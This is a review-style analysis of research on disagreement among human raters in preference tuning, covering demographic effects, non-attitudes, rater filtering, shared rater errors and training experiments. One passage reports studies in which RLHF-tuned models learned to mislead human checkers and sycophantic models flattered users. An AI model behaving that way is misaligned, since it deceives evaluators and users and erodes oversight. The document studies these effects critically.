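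Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models predict a rating better when given the rater's demographic profile. For individual raters, the profile made almost no difference. Nine models that worked from a prompt alone averaged 58.7% accuracy without the profile and 58.8% or 58.9% with it, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Four models that the researchers trained for the task did slightly worse with the profile.

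Profiles helped more when the researchers averaged the predictions for all the raters of a text. The rank correlation between predicted and actual opinion rose from 0.43 to 0.54 when the prompted models had to reason about how the rater's background might matter. Wang and colleagues explain this with a statistical model in which a rating is the sum of what people in general think of the text, a shift associated with the rater's background, and a remainder particular to that rater. As the number of raters, n, grows, the remainder averages out, with a variance proportional to 1/n, while the shifts associated with background remain.

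Profiles seem to help partly by making the models expect more disagreement in general, and not only by providing information about what particular groups think. Without profiles, the models expected far too much consensus. In 37% of cases, they estimated that fewer than 10% of people would object to a text, when this was true in only 17% of cases. With profiles and reasoning, they made that estimate in 26% of cases.

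Earlier attempts to predict individual raters' judgments had similar difficulties. Orlikowski and colleagues discussed the problem in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023). The ecological fallacy is the mistake of treating a fact about a group as a fact about each of its members. If women on average find a joke more offensive than men do, it doesn't follow that a particular woman will find it offensive. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models to predict individuals' judgments. Wang and colleagues count both papers among the studies in which demographic information helped little or made predictions worse.

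Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found very small differences between groups when people gave advice. They had 550 people, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, choose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being just as frightened of layoffs as the team. Ten people judged each dilemma. Raters from England, the United States and elsewhere all chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time. Women did so 41% of the time and men 43%. Leaving aside a few groups with fewer than 40 ratings, the largest gap for any trait was six points. People aged 18 to 34 chose the more empathetic action 47% of the time, and those aged 45 to 54 did so 41% of the time.

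These averages are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. If younger people favoured empathy more than older people at work but less at home, the average could show no difference between the age groups. A group's average can also hide particular cases. Japanese raters in Wang and colleagues' data were generally less likely than others to call a text offensive, but one of them objected to a post on a historically sensitive topic that most raters accepted. Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked raters to choose between actions, not between a model's answers, and too few of the raters came from outside two fairly similar countries for the study to reveal much about culture.

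### A reliable difference that explains 1% of the variation

A difference between groups can be real even when group membership is a very weak predictor of any one person's choice. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men choose between two versions of an answer, one with a joke and one without, and 55% of the women and 45% of the men choose the one without. The gap of ten percentage points has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

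But knowing a person's gender would only raise your chance of guessing their choice correctly from 50% to 55%. Two women would agree 50.5% of the time, and a woman and a man 49.5%. If a vote against the joke counts as 1 and a vote for it as 0, the total variance is 0.25, and the variance between the groups is 0.05², or 0.0025, which is 1% of the total. The other 99% is variation among women and among men.

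Percentages of variance can also make group differences sound smaller than they are. If two groups are equal in size and the overall split is 50–50, the share of variance explained by group membership is the square of the gap between the groups. The 6.2% in D3CODE would then correspond to a gap of about 25 points, such as 62% against 37%, and the 1.7% in DICES to about 13 points. These are only rough equivalents, because traits such as country have many categories and most texts don't divide people evenly.

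Even the ten-point gap could affect a model. A pool that was 70% women would reject the joke by 52 to 48, and a pool that was 70% men would accept it by 52 to 48. If tuning worked perfectly and the drift penalty was as weak as in the earlier examples (β = 0.1), a model tuned on the first pool's ratings would leave out the joke 69% of the time, and one tuned on the second pool's ratings would leave it out 31% of the time. If 80% of women and 70% of men had disliked the joke, both models would almost never tell it.

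The make-up of the rater pool matters most when opinion is closely divided, and it can matter then even if demographic traits barely predict what an individual rater thinks. This is a reason to check who the raters are, but not to assume that a rater speaks for her group or to give users answers based on their demographic profile.

### The subjects that divide people

Before their conversations, PRISM's participants scored how important various qualities are in a language model, from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that answers should be factual, well written and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed much less about whether it matters that a model is aligned with values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26. Raters would probably agree more about whether an answer explains a tax form clearly than about an answer on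 abortion.

The subject of the conversation also affected which models people liked. Zephyr, a small open model, did well when the subject was controversial but not when people could talk about anything, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. A developer who collects ratings only on routine tasks could therefore choose a model that people like much less when they talk to it about religion or politics.

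People who ask the same question and share a broad outlook can still prefer different answers. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of PRISM prompts that all asked whether God exists, from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. They report that people's preferences still differed even when the prompts were the same, though 14 people are too few to show how much of this was due to religion.

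People also disagree about what language is offensive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) analysed about 20,000 social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three raters. The raters disagreed about nearly half of the posts in the training portion. In the test portion, they disagreed about 68% of the posts labelled offensive, 51% of those labelled hateful and 36% of those labelled normal.

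Muhumuza and colleagues emphasise that 42.6% of the disputed test posts divided raters between "hateful" and "offensive", with nobody choosing "normal". That is somewhat more than the third expected if disputes were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels. In the other 57.4%, at least one rater chose "normal".

Groups of raters may disagree more when a text is about one of the groups. Goyal and colleagues, cited by Aroyo and colleagues, found that the toxicity ratings of African American and LGBTQ raters differed by a statistically significant amount from those of people in neither group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, cited by Muhumuza and colleagues, argue that a majority vote can be systematically wrong when the people a statement targets are a minority of the raters. Standpoint theory gives some reason to think that the targeted group judges such statements better, but we can't establish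 that by counting votes.

Both datasets were also built around conversations likely to divide raters. DICES consists of attempts to provoke a chatbot, and PRISM's participants were asked to have two-thirds of their conversations about values or controversies. Among those who had used language models before, the most common uses were research overviews (49%) and professional work (37%). Groups probably differ less about most answers to such requests, but neither dataset can show how much less.

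### Dissent and carelessness

Some disagreements arise from error rather than a difference of values, because people misread questions, get tired and click on the wrong box. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences from such errors. Their own filter shows why this is hard, since someone who labels all 350 conversations safe may not be paying attention, or may sincerely think that nothing a chatbot says is dangerous.

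Muhumuza and colleagues tested whether carelessness explained the disagreement between raters. The raters in their data had highlighted the words that justified each label, so the researchers could check whether people who disagreed had noticed different things, and mostly they hadn't. On posts that divided raters between "hateful" and "offensive", the average overlap in highlighted words, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label.

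This suggests that many raters saw the same problem but set different thresholds for calling it hateful. The data can't show where the thresholds came from, because each post has only three raters and there is no information about their backgrounds. Cultural differences therefore can't be distinguished from differences between individuals.

Algorithms can predict a rater's judgments from her own past ratings, without using demographics. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 such algorithms on 46 English-language datasets. The algorithms did worse for raters who often disagreed with others, and did not do significantly better for people who had supplied more ratings. Lowmanstone and colleagues take this as evidence that people with unpopular opinions may be harder for pluralistic systems to model.

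That would be a serious problem for rater pluralism, since these are the people it is most meant to include. But a rater who clicks at random also disagrees with others often, and no algorithm can predict her choices. The result probably reflects both kinds of rater, and the ratings alone don't show how many of each there are. Written comments would help separate them. PRISM's participants wrote an average of 29 words of feedback on each conversation, which is often enough to tell a considered objection from a random click.

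## Measurement studies: what a rating records

Preserving a 60–40 split makes sense if the 40 want something different from the 60, but some of the 40 may have no view. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, A and B, about car-free streets. Only 50 of them have an opinion, and they split 35 to 15 in favour of A. The other 50 click at random, which adds about 25 votes to each side. The total is about 60 for A and 40 for B, but only 15 people want B. A developer who trained a model to give B 40% of the time would mostly be reproducing guesses.

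Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper for the ICML conference, that researchers, even those who advocate pluralism, debate how to combine or represent preferences without first checking that the ratings reflect preferences.

### What can lie behind a click

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types:

- Non-attitudes: the rater has no opinion and answers because the task requires an answer.
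- Constructed preferences: the rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording can change it.
- Measurement artefacts: the rating comes from a problem with the task, such as a confusing scale or a rater who didn't read the answer.
- Genuine preferences: the judgment holds over time and across wordings, and fits the rater's other views.

They would discard or down-weight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and repair the task where it causes artefacts. They would apply the methods pluralists propose to genuine preferences only.

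The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question at different times were barely correlated. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions caused much of this instability, and that the underlying opinions were fairly stable. The same dispute arises over raters, because an inconsistent rating may result from a bad question as easily as from the rater having no opinion.

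Asking people twice helps separate firm opinions from guesses, but it hardly separates guesses from weak preferences. If the 100 raters judged the streets answers again a month later, the 50 with firm opinions would repeat their choices and about 25 of the 50 guessers would switch. But someone with a weak preference, who would choose A six times out of ten, would also switch 48% of the time. A developer should treat raters with weak preferences differently from guessers, because their votes record a mild leaning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such ratings can be defensible.

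Repeating the ratings also can't reveal that raters understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can score consistently while answering a different question. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they apply the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently in different groups. In these cases, they would fix the question instead of personalising the model.

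That seems right if the raters would agree once they knew what the developer meant. But people may read "helpful" differently because they want different kinds of help. Asking separately whether an answer is accurate, kind and practical would clear up the misunderstanding, but somebody would still have to decide how much each quality should count.

### Inconsistency in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, the dataset of conversations with people born in 75 countries. They found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By that measure, 136 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. The person had scored an identical answer twice in only 65 of them. In the other 71, the wording differed somewhere, so the person may have liked one version better.

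They also report that the median participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. This figure seems to come from a much larger set of about 44,000 pairs, which the paper uses to check its results. PRISM's 8,011 conversations, with up to four opening answers each, would yield up to 48,066 pairs of answers to the same prompt. Most of the 44,000 are therefore probably different answers to one prompt, which participants were supposed to score differently.

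The best evidence is a set of 44 cases in which the same person scored the same answer from the same model differently, by an average of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person wrote "Hello" on three occasions, received the same polite greeting each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

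The ratings of the greeting may be less absurd than they look. If participants compared the greeting with the other answers on the screen, it could deserve a 10 beside three livelier greetings and a 100 beside three broken ones. The classification also assumes that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so it tells us little that all 18 inconsistencies on such generic content were classified as non-attitudes.

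Ghafouri and colleagues argue that measurement fails most often on questions of value, but only four of their 44 PRISM cases concerned ethical or political content, and none of those four was classed as a non-attitude. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, they also can't say how common non-attitudes are overall.

### Does filtering change the verdict?

Their other dataset is PluriHarms, from *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people scored 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). The researchers chose mostly borderline requests from a pool in which a language model had written 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from innocent to plainly dangerous. The participants judged only the requests, so the data measure how people perceive harm, not which answers they prefer.

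As in other surveys of raters, the raters' backgrounds explained little of the variation in harm scores. Demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3% of it, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues also allowed for combinations of traits, while features of the requests accounted for 27%. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher scores, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones.

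Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores on seven pairs of similar requests and found differences of at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%). But they expected different scores for four of the pairs, and in about 106 of the 240 comparisons the rater did score the more harmful request clearly higher. The three pairs they judged equivalent are more informative. Scores on these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 17% of comparisons, and one person scored two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

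The group averages matter more for training. On a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people changed their score by more than 30 points, but they moved in both directions and the average changed by only one point. On the reactor pair, the average fell from 80 to 65. Using a large pool of raters would cancel out the individual changes on the app pair but not the drop on the reactor pair. The reactor requests may not have been equivalent, though, since one asked how to raise reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms" and the other asked how to maximise power output. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

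Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. For this test, they used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores vary about as much within a theme as across random sets.

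This ratio does not really measure consistency. Suppose one rater scores every request about self-harm 90 and every request about privacy 10. Another scores requests on both themes anywhere from 10 to 90, depending on the details. The first has a ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of about 1, even if the second would give the same scores tomorrow. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe requests, so a careful rater has good reason to vary her scores within a theme.

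The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where Ghafouri and colleagues divided the raters at the median ratio and repeatedly drew panels of five. Panels of the more consistent raters reached the opposite verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and panels of the less consistent raters did so on 11 (7%). These add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the published figure may be their sum. If so, filtering out the less consistent raters changed the verdict on 11% of requests.

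The paper doesn't compare this filtering with removing raters at random, which would also flip some close verdicts. As a rough estimate that isn't from the paper, if the share of people who call a request harmful were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the 150 requests, removing a random half of the raters would flip about 4% of the verdicts, or six requests. The real number is probably higher, because PluriHarms contains many borderline requests. Filtering by the ratio may well flip more verdicts than random removal, but chance could account for a good part of the 17 flips.

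A filter could also remove some groups more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits barely predicted a person's ratio, which is only somewhat reassuring because the analysis had just 97 raters and the uncertainty is large. The estimate for Black raters, for instance, is compatible with a difference larger than the standard deviation between raters.

The filter clearly removes people with a particular outlook. The more consistent half scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half would make the majority stricter. It would raise the overall average by about half of the 13 points, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe the whole difference as the effect of filtering. They take the difference as evidence that unreliable ratings are biased towards leniency. Another explanation is that stricter people judge by topic and more lenient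 people judge by the details of each request. In that case, a developer who used the filter to clean the data would remove one side of a real disagreement about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

### When people accept several answers

Pairwise comparisons can also create apparent conflict. A rater who chooses A over B may think that both are fine, or may find B unacceptable. To separate these cases, *Hidden Consensus* let 20 Malaysians accept or reject each answer on its own. Its 107 prompts were based on Malaysian online discussions and covered matters such as language, religion and privacy. For each prompt, three participants judged all three answers.

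On 85 of the prompts, or 79%, at least two answers were acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Training on a single winning answer would discard the other acceptable ones. *Hidden Consensus* interprets this result as evidence that different answers can be valid under different cultural, historical or regional frames.

Simple arithmetic, which the paper doesn't include, suggests a less interesting explanation. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. Suppose every acceptance were an independent event with that probability, unrelated to the prompt, the answer or the person. The chance that at least two of three people accept an answer would be

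3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72.

The chance that at least two of three answers reach that level would be

3 × 0.72² × 0.28 + 0.72³ ≈ 0.81,

or about 80% without rounding along the way. The study found 79%. If an answer needed all three votes, independence would predict that 18% of prompts have at least two such answers, and the study found 21.5%, a difference of only three or four prompts.

So the 79% shows that people accept several answers, but not that their acceptance follows cultural frames. Participants' written reasons were often sensible, though, and some were about culture. For example, participants accepted one answer about using Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice. But the study did not use participants' backgrounds to predict their judgments, and it could hardly have done so reliably with only 20 people,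 nine of them Chinese and several groups represented by a single person.

*Hidden Consensus* also claims that picking a single winner distorts which answers look popular. Answers labelled A won on 57 prompts and those labelled B on 36, although B answers received more acceptances overall, 220 to 212. But 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner, and the paper's definition allows any rule for breaking ties. Breaking ties in favour of the earlier label would give A this kind of lead.

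The study's format is more useful than its explanation. If 60 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B, but nearly all of them accept both, the choice between the answers hardly matters. If the 40 find A unacceptable, they have a complaint. A developer could distinguish these cases by also asking raters whether each answer is acceptable, without requiring anyone to disclose their ethnicity.

### Asking raters about their own position

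*Label from Somewhere* tested a much more demanding way to find out what a rating means. Its researchers recruited 30 crowd workers and asked them to describe their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. The workers then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for luxury skincare. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with the relevant parts of their identity, and explained the connection. Five also gave interviews.

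The reasons were much more informative than scores would have been. One Black woman referred to her gender when judging the job advertisement and to her ethnicity when judging the skincare one. Another praised the promise of "flawless fairness" because she was unhappy with her skin, while a white woman took the same line to mean she was ugly. A fixed demographic profile wouldn't have shown which part of a person's background mattered to a particular judgment.

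Some people also changed their minds. A worker who had called the job advertisement very fair later noticed that it required native English speakers, and objected that this could exclude bilingual people who speak perfect English. Her judgments would look inconsistent on a repeat test, although the second was better informed. Stability is therefore an imperfect sign of quality, especially since careless people can also give stable ratings.

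*Label from Somewhere* can't show how much the workers' social positions influenced their ratings. The study had no comparison group, the workers answered questions about their identities before they rated anything, and the researchers chose texts with obvious cues about gender. People in such a study will probably give explanations based on identity even if something else influenced their ratings. The paper acknowledges that some engagement may have been performative. The identity tags weren't always reliable either. One worker wrote mainly about people who couldn't afford luxury products but tagged only her gender.

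The process was also hard on some workers, who described guilt about their privilege, worries about privacy and painful childhood memories. A few gave answers as short as "Women". The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or about £2.40 per text. That is affordable for a few difficult prompts but not for hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and the researchers suggest using the method selectively.

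### Mistakes that raters share

Inconsistency can be detected in the data. But if raters all make the same mistake, their ratings look like reliable evidence, and adding more raters doesn't correct the error.

Much of the early evidence is about confidence and flattery. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared answers that models were made to write with varying assertiveness, and found that raters were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed preference data collected by Anthropic and found that agreement with the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred.

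Later work showed that training can exploit such weaknesses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading and programming questions. After RLHF, the answers were more convincing but no more correct. People approved incorrect answers more often, by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming ones.

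The problem persisted in newer models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had people discuss personal conflicts with flattering and less flattering models. The flattering models made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet people rated those models' answers as better. The effects remained after the researchers controlled for demographic traits, which suggests that a demographically varied pool of raters would share much of this bias.

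None of these studies compared varied and uniform pools directly, so they don't prove that variety is useless against shared errors. They suggest that other kinds of variety would work better. A man who asks a model whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding may enjoy hearing that he was, as may flattered users in every country, but his sister probably wouldn't. A developer could ask people to judge such answers while imagining themselves on the other side of the conflict, or ask people with no stake in it. For factual errors, raters need time and access to sources more than they need varied backgrounds.

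### Which disagreements call for pluralism

A developer who sees a 60–40 vote can try to find out what produced it before deciding whether to preserve it:

| What produced the split | How to find out | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Many raters have no view | Offer "no opinion"; ask some people again later | Leave those ratings out |
| The wording or order of the answers sways people | Vary both and compare the results | A more specific question |
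| Raters understand "helpful" differently | Ask them what they meant | Separate scores for accuracy, kindness and practicality |
| Some raters have a fact wrong | Check the fact | Sources, or discussion among raters |
| Most raters accept both answers | Ask about each answer separately | Either answer will do |
| Raters understand the question and want different things | The split survives all these checks | Pluralism |

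Varied raters can still help to spot an ambiguous question or a wrong fact, but only the case in the last row justifies preserving their disagreement. Real disagreement may look unstable at first if people are new to an issue and need to think about it. The developer should then give them information and time before concluding that they have no view.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items as a check would add $250 to a $5,000 rating project. They recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items for each rater, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't remember their first answer.

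## Training experiments: what changes when the raters or the rules change

Differences in what raters want may not change the model, because the result also depends on the candidate answers, the aggregation rule and the tuning. The obvious test is to train models that differ only in the human input and compare them. Several experiments come close, though most change the rules for using human judgments rather than the people who supply them.

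### Models tuned on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. All the prompts concerned gender, and many came from collections designed to provoke bad answers. A model without safety training wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to adopt a role, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each of the 1,761 answers received about three ratings per quality.

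Ali and colleagues report that men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did. This is a difference in odds, so if half of the women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of the men would. The odds that Black participants found an answer emotionally aware were 44% higher than for White participants, which would raise 50% agreement to 59%. Conservatives also found the answers more emotionally aware than liberals did. Country made no significant difference to any of the five ratings, though comparing Germany with the United States is a weak test of cultural difference.

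Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to tune seven open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained separate versions on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the tuned models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

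Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models tuned on men's. For emotional awareness, models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant. Ali and colleagues did not tune any models by country.

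These differences compare pools made up entirely of one group. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of women, raising that share from 40% to 60% would lower the toxicity score by 0.007. Even a change this small might matter for some prompts, since an average over many answers can hide a large change in a few.

Chance could also explain more of these differences than the significance tests suggest. The result doesn't depend on any one of the seven models tested, but all seven learned from the same people. There were only 138 Black participants, so each set of ratings in that comparison had at most 690 ratings. Participants also rated answers drawn at random, so the two groups judged partly different answers. The experiment lacked a useful control, which would be to split the raters at random, tune a model on each half, and see how far apart the two models are. None of the other experiments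 described here repeats the comparison with new raters.

### What the developer does with the ratings

Ali and colleagues also kept the participants the same and varied the technical choices. Most of these had larger effects on toxicity than the raters' gender did:

| What differed | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or two-point scale | 0.044 |
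| All ratings or a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Direct preference optimization or GRPO | 0.139 |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each one scores relative to the others. In that comparison, Ali and colleagues tuned the models for toxicity and emotional awareness together. They created the two-point ratings by dropping the neutral ratings from the five-point scale and converting the rest, so the models tuned on two-point ratings also had less data.

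The comparison with majority voting matters most for rater pluralism. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untuned models, while a majority vote reduced it by 0.158, hence the claim that preserving disagreement works 53% better. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

One problem is that the methods leave different amounts of data for training. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 ratings of toxicity, while a majority vote gives at most one for each of the 1,761 answers. Using only unanimous ratings leaves roughly 260 answers, because raters disagreed at least slightly on 85% of them. Models unsurprisingly learned much less from the unanimous ratings, and Ali and colleagues report no comparison with equal amounts of data.

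But the amount of data can't explain everything. Averaging the ratings also leaves one label per answer, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229, about 95% of the reduction from keeping every rating. The majority vote probably also did badly because Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. With about three raters and five possible ratings, all three can easily choose different ones. If three people rate an answer 1, 4 and 5 for toxicity, the "majority" verdict has a one in three chance of being 1. Majority voting did barely better than keeping only the first rater's rating, which reduced toxicity by 0.146.

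The experiment gives developers a good reason to use everyone's ratings, and a reason to avoid majority votes among three people on a five-point scale. It gives them much less reason to preserve disagreement, because averaging the ratings worked nearly as well, even though an average doesn't record whether anyone dissented.

### Whose idea of toxicity?

GPT-4o-mini judged the models tuned on White and liberal participants' ratings to be more emotionally aware, which Ali and colleagues describe as an improvement. But Black and conservative participants had found more of the original answers emotionally aware, so they may have recognised forms of emotional awareness that GPT-4o-mini didn't. They might therefore find the models tuned on their own ratings more emotionally aware.

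Two human experts checked the judge on 50 answers and agreed with its scores 85% of the time on average. The differences between groups were under five percentage points, much smaller than the 15% disagreement. The judge's random errors would mostly cancel out over many answers, but a consistent bias toward one group's way of expressing sympathy would not, and a check of 50 answers could easily miss it.

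A fairer test would have men and women rate both models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. If both groups found the model tuned on women's ratings less toxic, the women's ratings would have been more useful by a shared standard. If each group preferred the model tuned on its own ratings, neither model would be better in any neutral sense.

Treating lower toxicity as success also favours whichever raters object most. This is reasonable for models that have no safety training and often produce abuse. But a model can get a perfect toxicity score by refusing to discuss anything, so toxicity would be a poor measure of success for a model that is already cautious. Participants also rated helpfulness, but Ali and colleagues didn't use it to evaluate the tuned models.

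### Choosing among answers that are nearly the same

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the answers the raters compare are secular, the ratings can't capture that difference, whoever the raters are.

The example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often this happens. The study surveyed 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast. Most sets of answers varied along one of two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values,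 which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

In every country, people's average choices varied widely around the middle of both scales. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models. In English, nearly all of the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that included only 41% of people's scores.

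Some of the spread among people is probably noise, because each participant saw only about seven prompts for each scale. Someone choosing at random would typically score about 0.15 from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. But noise doesn't explain why the models all leaned the same way.

The two scales accounted for little of the difference between countries. Most of the variation was between people in the same country, which fits the surveys in which background barely predicted a person's ratings. For everyday prompts like these, a developer could find a good deal of disagreement without recruiting abroad.

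Developers usually generate candidate answers by sampling them independently, with some randomness in word choice. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers this way, only 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values and 30% included one expressing survival values, averaged across models. More randomness didn't reliably help, because it can change the wording without changing the values.

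Their remedy is to have one model write all four answers together, with an instruction to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction doesn't mention religion or security, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%.

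Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could learn more from these candidates. They used prompts from PRISM to fine-tune two Llama models towards each of the four values. With ordinary candidates, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the original models only about half the time, as expected by chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With the new candidates, the fine-tuned models did better about 70% to 90% of the time.

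GPT-4o took the place of human raters in this tuning test. It chose the answer that better expressed the target value, then judged the results by the same standard. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the candidate answers, but it assumes raters who consistently want one thing. A single reward model trained on the choices of a public with mixed preferences would still have to combine those choices, with the problems that social choice theory predicts.

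Even so, if a developer diversifies the rater pool and the model hardly changes, the candidate responses may have been too similar for the new raters to express their views. Ali and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having the model answer from different perspectives, including a patriarchal one. An ordinary pipeline might therefore show smaller differences between men's and women's ratings than they found.

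The remedy is also easy to apply, since it needs only a different prompt. But it doesn't guarantee that the candidates include what a particular group wants, because the model still determines how they differ. For Priya's retirement speech, the model might write a religious version and a secular one that both call her an inspiration for coming to work.

### Principles written by the public

A developer can also let a varied group write the rules. In Constitutional AI, a model judges responses by written principles, and its judgments replace some of the human ratings in training. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to help write those principles. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company couldn't balance it by race, and the researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative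 AI.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive ones. An algorithm sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did.

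Suppose 95% of an 800-member group and 50% of a 200-member group agree with a statement. It has 86% support overall, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475. That is below the cut-off of about 0.72, the score for a statement with 85% support in both groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because the smaller group in this example can block a statement that 86% of people support. But the algorithm protects only the groups it finds in the votes. Wheelchair users, for instance, would be protected only if they voted alike and differently from everyone else.

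The rule selects shared principles, so it also leaves out most of what people disagree about. It suits developers seeking an overlapping consensus better than those trying to preserve conflicting views.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one that Anthropic had written for its Claude models. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it told the model what to do more often than what to avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human ratings for helpfulness:

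| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ test) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Helpfulness to human raters (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |

The helpfulness scores are too close to tell apart. Raters found a small difference in harm of 22 Elo points, which means one model would win about 53% of comparisons. It is unclear which model is less harmful, because Huang and colleagues treat a higher score as less harmful in their text but label the score "harmfulness" in their table.

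The most surprising result is that the model with the public's constitution reflected Americans' political opinions less well, by two or three percentage points for every political group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give opinions, in line with the public's emphasis on impartiality. What people want from a model can therefore differ from their own opinions, so a developer who used ratings only to match the distribution of public opinion could end up with a model that the public would not have asked for.

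The experiment shows that a model can be trained on principles written by the public without becoming noticeably less capable. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed those principles, and *C3AI* (2025), a later framework for writing and testing constitutions, said that how closely such models follow specific principles had still not been investigated. According to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles.

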